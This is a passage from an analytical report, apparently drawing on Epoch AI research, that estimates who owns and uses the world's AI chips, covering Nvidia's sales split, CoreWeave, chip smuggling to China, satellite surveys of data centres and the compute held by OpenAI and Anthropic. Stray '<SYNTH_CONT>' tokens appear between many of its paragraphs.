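| Oracle | 5% | 7–8% |

Without Meta, the 2025 shares add up to 46% or 47%, a little below the roughly 50% that Nvidia gave for most of the year, perhaps because the averages include the weaker last quarter. The shares are also linked, so if Google's is too high, another buyer's is probably too low. Epoch AI warns against reading too much into overlapping 90% intervals. It can be almost certain that one company owns more than another even if their intervals overlap, because much of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, and a higher total would raise both companies' holdings.

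Nvidia has since begun to give the split in dollars. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. Of this, $60.1 billion, or 56%, came from a category called Hyperscale, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The other $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. This second group's share was 44.1%, slightly below the 45.3% that the investor Tunguz (2026) gave for the previous quarter in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*.

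These figures don't match the older ones well. The summary gives growth of 195% for the second group. If that means growth over a year, the group had only about 31% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2025, and Hyperscale had 69%. Epoch AI's estimate for the five hyperscalers in 2025 is closer to 60%. Either the five bought more than Epoch AI estimated or Nvidia's new category includes more companies. The second explanation seems more likely, because Nvidia put its top five at slightly over half in the next quarter.

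### From revenue to chips

A hyperscaler's share of revenue is slightly lower than its share of chips, because large buyers get discounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less than neoclouds for Hopper and Blackwell servers. Let *d* be the discount, *h* the hyperscalers' share of the chips, and *P* the price that everyone else pays. The average price is then:

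h × P × (1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P × (1 − h×d)

Dividing this by the hyperscalers' own price, P × (1 − d), gives the number of chips that they get for each chip they could have bought at the average price:

correction = (1 − h×d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 50% and d = 10%, the correction is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.056. If the full price is $40,000, hyperscalers pay $36,000 and the average price is $38,000. A hyperscaler that spent $3.6 billion would get 100,000 chips, but dividing its spending by the average price would give about 94,700. With a discount of 5%, the correction falls to 1.026.

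Strictly, *h* should be a share of chips, but Nvidia's "half" is a share of revenue. Allowing for this changes 1.056 to 1.053, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty about the discount. At a 10% discount, buyers who pay full price also get about 5% fewer chips than their spending would suggest.

Epoch AI also leaves out the slower chips that Nvidia designed for China, which American hyperscalers have no reason to buy, and assumes that the hyperscalers otherwise buy the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers.

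### CoreWeave, counted from its filings

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is the best-documented owner. Its business is almost entirely AI compute, mostly on Nvidia chips, and it has published how many GPUs it was running and the power capacity of its data centres.

| End of year | GPUs | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17,000 | 10 |
| 2023 | 53,000 | 70 |
| 2024 | 250,000 | 360 |
| 2025 | not published | 850 |

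During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Nearly all of the new GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, which are rated at 700 watts each, since Nvidia sold few Blackwells before the end of the year. Epoch AI gets almost the same total, 1,454 watts per GPU, by taking a server's power per GPU and adding 14% for equipment outside the server. The agreement suggests that CoreWeave's megawatts are IT power.

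For 2023, Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its older, lower-power chips, which freed about 5 megawatts. That left room for 65 megawatts of new H100s, or about 44,200 chips at 1,472 watts each. Epoch AI estimates that the fleet had about 249,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and counts them as roughly the same number of H100e. A few thousand were probably older models with less computing power than an H100, too few to change the total much.

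The estimate for 2025 is less certain, because CoreWeave published only its power capacity in megawatts. The 490 megawatts it added could have powered 333,000 H100s or, at Epoch AI's estimate of 2,080 watts each, 236,000 B200s. Since a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, the B200s would provide nearly 600,000 H100e, 80% more than the H100s.

Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling outside China. It also assumes a delay between sale and installation, which shrinks from a full quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks by the end of the year, because by then CoreWeave was expanding so quickly that storing a quarter's purchases would have tied up billions of dollars. On these assumptions, CoreWeave added about 247,000 GPUs, or 532,000 H100e, bringing the total deployed at the end of 2025 to about 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000.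 Epoch AI's estimate of what CoreWeave owned is higher, at 852,000 H100e, because it includes chips that were probably waiting for power.

Epoch AI checks the estimate against CoreWeave's revenue. If H100s and H200s rent for $2 an hour and Blackwells for $3, and customers rent the chips 80% of the time, the estimated fleet would have earned $4.93 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion. But the 249,000 GPUs it had at the start of the year would account for about $3.5 billion of the $4.93 billion, while the many chips it added in the last quarter had little time to earn anything. The check therefore mainly tests the number of older chips, which was the least uncertain part of the estimate because CoreWeave had published it.

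A second check uses the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle provides compute to OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of IT power in March 2026, or 864 H100e per megawatt. At that ratio, CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would hold 734,000 H100e, 6% below the main estimate.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Abilene uses Blackwells, while much of CoreWeave's power went to older chips that do less work per watt. The CoreWeave model uses about 680 H100e per megawatt for H100s and 1,200 for B200s, so Abilene's ratio should have been much higher than 864. If CoreWeave's 2025 additions had only Abilene's ratio, they would come to 423,000 H100e and the whole fleet to about 670,000, far below the 90% interval. Abilene's ratio may be low because some of its power was for chips that weren't installed yet. Even so, the comparison doesn't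 support an interval as narrow as 3% on either side.

### Joint owners, middlemen and outside buyers

Ownership is often less clear than for CoreWeave. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys all the compute, while the data-centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. OpenAI has no known stake in it. Like Colossus 2, Meta's planned Hyperion data centre will have outside investors. Such projects often use a joint venture or a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold particular assets and the debts on them.

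Epoch AI generally assigns all of the chips to the technology company involved. This makes sense for identifying who decides how the chips are used, but it overstates the company's financial ownership, and Epoch AI advises against using its figures to measure that. When a company pledges chips as security for a loan, Epoch AI still assigns them to that company.

Server makers such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro also make it harder to identify who owns the chips. Nvidia's filings give the revenue shares of its largest direct customers without naming them, but many of those customers are server makers, so the figures are little help in finding owners. In a recent financial year, about 20% of Nvidia's revenue came from customers with headquarters in Taiwan. Nvidia estimated that 76% of the data-centre revenue from these customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

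Nvidia makes estimates of this kind from purchase orders, product specifications and other records. Its statement that large cloud companies bring in half of its revenue presumably rests on the same method, so Epoch AI's calculation would also start from an estimate. Some of the chips in a hyperscaler's total for one quarter may also still be with a server maker. Epoch AI avoids this problem for xAI by counting the chips at xAI's data centres, about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, but that method tends to miss delivered chips that aren't running yet.

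Anthropic's direct purchases of TPUs are large enough to affect estimates of Google's holdings. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s from Broadcom, and Epoch AI took remarks by Broadcom's chief executive to mean that one gigawatt of them would arrive in 2026. At about 1,700 watts per chip, that is roughly 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up with 10% to 20% of the year's TPUs. Continuing to assign every TPU to Google would overstate its holdings by that amount, and Epoch AI ranked Google as the largest owner at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs.

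There is less evidence about who buys AMD's chips than about who buys Nvidia's. Omdia attributed about half of the 2024 sales of AMD's main AI chip to Meta and 30% to Microsoft. Epoch AI had no better data for 2025, so it applied the same shares to that year, with a range of 30% to 60% for Meta.

### The owners called "Other"

Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute is left after Epoch AI has counted the hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave. Epoch AI puts most of it in a category called "Other", and neoclouds may own more than half of this remainder. Nvidia also reports that "sovereign AI" brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments outside the United States promote these projects to build up national computing capacity, but companies usually own them. Many of those companies are neoclouds, so adding sovereign AI to the neocloud total would count some chips twice. Among the companies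 that buy chips for their own use, Tesla reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025.

Most of these holdings are probably small. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. But that comparison doesn't cover Asia, where a little-known company, Megaspeed, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, some of which may now be in China.

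### Chips smuggled to China

The sales total includes smuggled chips, but under the wrong owner. US export controls bar sales of Nvidia's best chips to China without a licence, so smugglers get them through companies elsewhere. Nvidia records an ordinary sale to a server maker or a small cloud company. Epoch AI assumes that none of the chips it has assigned to hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were smuggled to China. Accounting for smuggling therefore moves chips from "Other" to China and leaves the largest owners' totals unchanged.

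Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about 3% of the world's compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI combined two calculations, one based on chips that left legitimate supply chains and the other on chips for sale in China.

The first calculation adds up the smuggling cases in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100e. Nearly 90% of that comes from two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light.

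A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the chips in the smaller cases reached China, the total is about 190,000 H100e. Taking off 20% for inaccurate reports leaves 153,000. The true total is then about 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling is detected, 1.5 million if a tenth is, and 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a similar range. Nobody has measured the detection rate, and Epoch AI chose a median of 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

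The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a dealer. The median for both years is 700,000 H100e. The method comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS described the data as patchy and probably unreliable.

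Epoch AI then averaged the simulated results of the two calculations, giving more weight to the first. Averaging narrows the range because a high result from one calculation is often averaged with a low result from the other. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is therefore higher than the lower limit of either calculation alone (180,000 and 230,000). This narrowing would be justified if the two calculations had unrelated errors, but they share some cases. An estimate of 452,000 H100e from the newsletter ChinaTalk isn't independent support either, since it builds on the CNAS figures.

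The Supermicro case has become stronger since Epoch AI published its estimate. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker, which is not a defendant, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The only specific figure the indictment gives for servers that reached China is $510 million, in the spring of 2025, but it alleges that most of the rest went there too.

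One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Prosecutors alleged that he helped set up dummy servers for a US inspection after the real ones had gone to China. Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Supermicro's co-founder denies the charges. The plea leaves little doubt that there was a scheme, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China.

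The evidence against Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had found the equivalent of 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than the company had imported. Epoch AI counts the missing chips as 111,000 H100e in its list of cases, but its model allows for the possibility that none went to China. US authorities have since confirmed a criminal investigation, and Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) adds that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

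On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. The filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), refers to a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that diversion happened. Singapore is still investigating, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census found all the missing chips, the total in Epoch AI's list of cases would fall by almost 40%.

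Trade statistics can provide evidence of smuggling even when no one is caught. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 analysis, which found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the gap would amount to about 180,000 H100e. But two countries' trade figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, and not every server contains AI chips. Megaspeed also had data centres in Malaysia, so Epoch AI may have already counted some of these chips.

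Individual shipments account for far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China, worth about $13.4 million. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, and considers both counts almost certainly too low. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, they contained about 7,300 chips.

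## Finding and measuring data centres from outside

Tracing chips from sales records to their final owner is difficult, even without smuggling. Researchers can also find the buildings where the chips run and estimate how many each one holds. A large AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI uses such images to compile a public inventory, which covered 99 sites by late November 2026.

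### Finding a site

Most searches for data centres begin with text. Epoch AI collects leads from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then looks for the exact location in satellite images. For example, it learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centres in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, the researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre in Indiana. They also found new Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio.

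Starting from the images alone is much harder, because a data centre and a warehouse can both be huge buildings with flat, pale roofs. Three features in combination give an AI data centre away:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, usually on the roof or along the walls.
- **Backup generators:** plain boxes in regular rows beside the building, usually diesel-powered and without visible fans.
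- **A substation:** in the United States, a grey slab with transformers and cables on it. In China it is often inside a building of its own.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says that a warehouse is more likely than a data centre to have only lorries and loading bays around its edges. Even so, the report expresses doubt that analysts could find large data centres without a lead.

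Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels ten metres across, which is detailed enough to show cleared land and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres or less. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

A series of images also gives construction dates, which can differ from those the company reports. In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from 3 April, which showed unfinished foundations. The steel seems not to have neared completion until August. Khazna's April statement also gave December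 2026 as the completion date for the first phase, so anyone who relied on the original announcement would have counted the site as operational more than a year too early.

### What permits and drones add

Satellite images can't show what a company plans to build on land it has not yet cleared, and they often leave it unclear who owns a site. Permits can fill some of these gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often install enough backup power to cover a site's peak demand, in which case the generators' total capacity gives a rough estimate of that demand. But the largest AI data centres increasingly have much less backup, so this method would underestimate their demand. Applications for gas turbines can be even more informative, with blueprints, the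 number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

Other local records also help. For Crusoe's Goodnight data centre, Epoch AI drew on an agreement that reduced the developer's taxes. Electricity companies sometimes publish figures. At Colossus 1, one substation was to supply 150 megawatts, and a later one looked about the same size in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that the later one would also supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the amount the local utility had said it would add.

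The equipment at a site can differ from what its permit allows. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus 1. In July the company received approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

Drones can get close enough to identify the exact type of cooling and power equipment. Some carry thermal cameras, which help show whether a building has started operating. Satellites may soon do part of this job. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 metres, probably fine enough to show heat from individual buildings.

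### From fans to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment. It collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The site's power then follows from two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

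The cooling overhead allows for heat from equipment other than computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a data centre's total power capacity to the power capacity of its IT equipment, whereas ordinary PUE compares average energy use over a period. Epoch AI normally sets peak PUE at 1.2 if the data centre belongs to a hyperscaler and at 1.4 if it doesn't.

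One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 megawatts per tower, or 210.5 megawatts altogether. Epoch AI could check this figure because a permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

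144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but both are for cooling, and converting cooling to IT power is far less certain here. The cooling overhead should be no larger than the peak PUE, so the formula with a PUE of 1.2 would give the building at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's directory entry for the site, *Google Omaha*, lists only 79 megawatts for each building. Google may have installed far more cooling than its computers need, perhaps as a reserve or for later expansion.

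The next step is to convert IT power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of a server. IT overhead, 1.14, is the same allowance for equipment outside the server as in the CoreWeave estimate. For Nvidia's GB200 system the two multiply to about 1.74. Each B200 chip in that system has a power rating of about 1,200 watts, so it needs 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power. For a site with 100 megawatts, the calculation is:

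100,000,000 ÷ 2,088 = about 48,000 chips

The site would hold 48,000 B200s, which would provide 120,000 H100e at roughly 2.5 H100e each. Confusing B200s with GB200s can cause a factor-of-two error, because each GB200 contains two B200s and the site would therefore hold only 24,000 GB200s. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who write of "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean individual B200s.

The same 100 megawatts would support very different amounts of compute with other chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for five sites.

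| Site | Main chips | IT power (megawatts) | Total H100e | H100e per 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | Nvidia Blackwell | 824 | 1,019,000 | 124,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | Nvidia | 636 | 769,000 | 121,000 |
| Omaha (Google) | TPU | 237 | 199,000 | 84,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | Trainium | 1,037 | 818,000 | 79,000 |
| Horinger (Huawei) | Ascend | 170 | 81,000 | 48,000 |

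The first two rows are close to the worked example, but they don't test it independently, because Epoch AI's figures use much the same assumptions. Abilene's ratio was only 86,000 in March 2026, probably because it didn't yet have enough chips to use all its power.

Outsiders often don't know which chips are in a building, so Epoch AI assumes they are the ones the owner was acquiring about a quarter before it opened. For three Google buildings in Omaha with the same power, this assumption leads to very different compute estimates. The first, which opened in April 2024, is estimated at 40,000 H100e, the second at 48,000, and the third, which probably opened in June 2026, at 111,000. If Google had put older TPUs in the third building, the satellite images would look the same, but the estimate would be far too high.

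This step also makes the site survey depend partly on the ownership estimates, and some of those, such as xAI's, come from the survey itself. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the ownership data that came from other evidence.

### Accuracy and known failures

Epoch AI compared its cooling model's estimates with reference values from other evidence, such as a known number of chips, and found that the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those values. In the two cases where the researchers could find a site's true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. However, the largest error was higher at first, and the researchers then tuned the model using some of the same reference data. The range is therefore better evidence of how well the model fits familiar sites than of how accurate it would be at a new one.

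Epoch AI also estimates that its figure for IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts. Estimates based on manufacturers' specifications can be off by up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1 ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300.

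More evidence can narrow the range considerably. For Abilene, Epoch AI had six sources for facility power, including direct reports, the cooling equipment and the number of chips. Estimates from these sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and the researchers settled on 147.

The worst known error came from misidentifying the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 gigawatts, and the researchers caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller mistake of the same kind might have gone unnoticed.

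Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model can't measure them, though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. Until then, estimates for Amazon have to rely more on permits, company statements and comparisons with other buildings.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in late 2024 that satellite images were of limited use for tracking it, because power consumption and the number and type of chips are hard to determine from them. Later results have partly answered the objection about power, at least for large sites with visible cooling. The objection about chip type still holds, since analysts have to infer the type from other evidence.

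### What the survey misses

Epoch AI's survey of data centres has grown quickly. It began with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In late November its 99 sites had 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other loads. On 3 December Epoch AI estimated that the survey covered 46% of the AI compute in operation, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate the world total as well as the compute at each site.

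The missing part is probably a mixture of smaller, older and Chinese sites. Epoch AI says data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and there are many of them. It also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024 and has found few in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, an online map based on Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in the September version were Chinese.

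If Epoch AI's central estimates are right, hyperscalers own much of the compute that the survey misses. They own over 70% of the world's compute by those estimates, and the survey covers 46%. Even if hyperscalers owned every site in the survey, they would also own at least 24 of the missing 54 percentage points. The real figure is higher because the survey includes sites they don't own, such as Colossus 1 and 2.

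For this reason, adding up the surveyed sites by owner would give misleading market shares. SpaceX has concentrated its chips at two enormous sites that are easy to find. Google and Amazon can spread theirs over many ordinary cloud data centres, so the survey is likely to miss a larger part of their compute. The survey is more useful for checking a company's claims about a particular site, or for setting a minimum for its total compute.

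### How well this works in China

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what analysts can learn about a Chinese site without access to it. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, noticed that those in the North zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others. They concluded that the North zone buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because servers with such chips tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average. That left four completed buildings in the other zones, with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of IT power.

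The images also gave clues about which buildings were running. One showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, some fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that the blades were moving while the satellite took the picture. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs. A local government notice indicated that construction of the fourth had finished by September, and Cottier and Bye expected it to start operating in December.

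A building with enough cooling for its racks may not have servers in all of them. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for data centres in the area. Applying that rate to the four buildings' 286 megawatts gives roughly 216 megawatts, of which the three buildings in operation account for 170. The rate is an average for the whole district, so Huawei's buildings could be fuller or emptier.

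To estimate the chips at Horinger, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei used its own Ascend models and installed them about four months after they appeared in the sales estimates. They estimated 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together provide 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2 has about seven times as much IT power as Horinger but 18 times as much compute, because Huawei's chips provide less compute per watt. Comparing the sites by megawatts would therefore greatly understate the American lead.

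Horinger was a favourable case because Huawei designs AI chips and has strong reasons to use them in its own data centre. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100e. Epoch AI can say only that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses the chips, which it estimates are Ascend 910Cs. If they were B200s, the same power would support about 265,000 H100e, more than twice as much. Images can't show which chips are installed, and anyone using smuggled chips has a strong reason not to disclose them.

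Chinese documents are often less helpful than American ones. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, who compiled a worldwide list of AI supercomputers, found that official announcements often omitted the type and number of chips. Some gave a total for several campuses, or counted racks instead of chips. Satellite images can therefore show a lot about the size and timing of a Chinese data centre, but much less about its chips or who owns them.

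### Counting by country

Epoch AI's survey has a lower capacity threshold for foreign sites than for American ones, so it is a poor basis for estimating national shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates those shares from public reports instead. It lists about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each of which, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the listed systems' total performance and China about 15%. Companies owned roughly 80% of the total, up from less than 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest.

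The list included only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and its coverage varied widely by owner and chip type. It had 43% of Meta's compute, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's. It covered 20% to 37% of H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs. Pilz and colleagues therefore did not compare individual companies.

They had more confidence in the national shares, partly because a separate estimate of China's total compute suggested that their coverage there was also 10% to 20%. But the shares could still be far off if coverage differed within that range. If the list included 20% of American compute but only 10% of China's, the true American lead would be 2.5 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. If the coverage rates were reversed, it would be 10 to 1.

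The size of the American lead also depends on the unit. The 75% and 15% shares, a ratio of 5 to 1, are for 16-bit arithmetic. In H100e, which use 8-bit speed where a chip supports it, the American systems had 850,000, the Chinese 110,000 and the European Union's 50,000, so the American lead over China was nearly 8 to 1. The list is also already out of date, since Colossus 2 alone now has more compute than all those American, Chinese and European systems combined.

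A commercial survey gives a much smaller American lead, but it covers all kinds of data centres, not just those for AI. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) gives SemiAnalysis figures of 56 gigawatts for American data-centre capacity by the end of 2026 and over 24 for China's. Many Chinese facilities also have empty space. China's capacity is difficult to measure even in gigawatts, with published estimates differing by a factor of 15.

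The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts cloud regions instead of chips or power. A cloud region is a physical hub where a provider offers computing services to customers. In *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues used major cloud providers' public information to find where these regions are and which accelerators they offer. The OECD groups recent chips such as the H100 and TPUv7 separately from less capable or older ones such as Nvidia's L4 and P100. The United States and China host nearly half of the regions equipped for AI, according to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*.

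*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a three-way division of the world based on an earlier census of cloud regions. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to developing AI models, and those in the "Compute South" have chips suited mainly to running them. The rest are a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful AI capacity.

This method works well for finding out whether a country has any advanced chips for rent. It is much less useful for measuring concentration, because a region counts once whether it has a thousand chips or a hundred thousand. It also leaves out data centres outside the major public clouds, so Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, would add nothing to the American count.

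Counting the chips within a country's borders also doesn't show who controls them. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu therefore consider the cloud provider and the type of accelerator as well as the territory in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a 2025 paper cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. The users may be in yet another country. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western clouds, so counting only the chips inside China understates the compute available to Chinese companies.

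## Estimating who uses the chips and how fully

Developers rent chips from owners in their own countries as well as abroad, so a table of owners is a poor guide to which developers have the most compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the capacity available to five frontier developers for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). It does not estimate how much of that capacity is in use, so estimating utilization requires other evidence.

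### OpenAI, from power and from spending

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts for the end of 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. To convert gigawatts to H100e, researchers have to decide what kind of power OpenAI meant and which chips were using it.

Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on OpenAI having meant IT power. If OpenAI meant the power of whole facilities, the estimate for 2025 would drop to just over a million H100e, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low. After small allowances for rounding and other errors, the model's median is 1,950 megawatts of IT power.

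For the chips, Epoch AI assumes that each year's new megawatts went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling outside China, with a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. The older chips stay in the fleet, because OpenAI reportedly rents on contracts of several years. The mix matters a lot. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts of IT power and a B200 about 2,090, so a megawatt supports 688 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of B200s. With H100s alone OpenAI would have had 1.34 million H100e, and with B200s alone 2.36 million. Epoch AI's median falls between the two:

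1,950 megawatts × 892 H100e per megawatt = 1.74 million H100e

The 90% interval is 1.25 to 2.19 million.

A second model starts from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud compute, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. OpenAI's fleet was growing all year, so the annual total understates what it was spending by December. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by then. The fleet follows from the price:

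H100e = yearly spending rate ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Epoch AI's median estimate from this method is 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. At $24 billion of spending a year, the median works out to about $1.70 per H100e-hour.

The two results for 2025 differ by only 6%, and the methods share few inputs, so the agreement is some evidence for the estimates. It is probably also partly luck, since the spending model's figure for the end of 2024 is about a third higher than the power model's (506,000 H100e against 384,000). Epoch AI prefers the power model because OpenAI stated its year-end capacity directly. Nvidia's annual report gives some loose support, mentioning an "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, whose cloud purchases contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue.

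### Anthropic's power and spending

Anthropic has not published its total capacity. The best figure for the end of 2025 is 1.4 gigawatts, from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. OpenAI had a reason to make its lead look large, and Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

Anthropic also uses a wider range of chips. Epoch AI assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 used about half of the power, at 754 H100e per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and TPUs used the rest, at 977. The average is about 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100e, with an interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

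Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet the memo puts its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's possible explanations for the gap include late growth, cheaper chips and differences in accounting.

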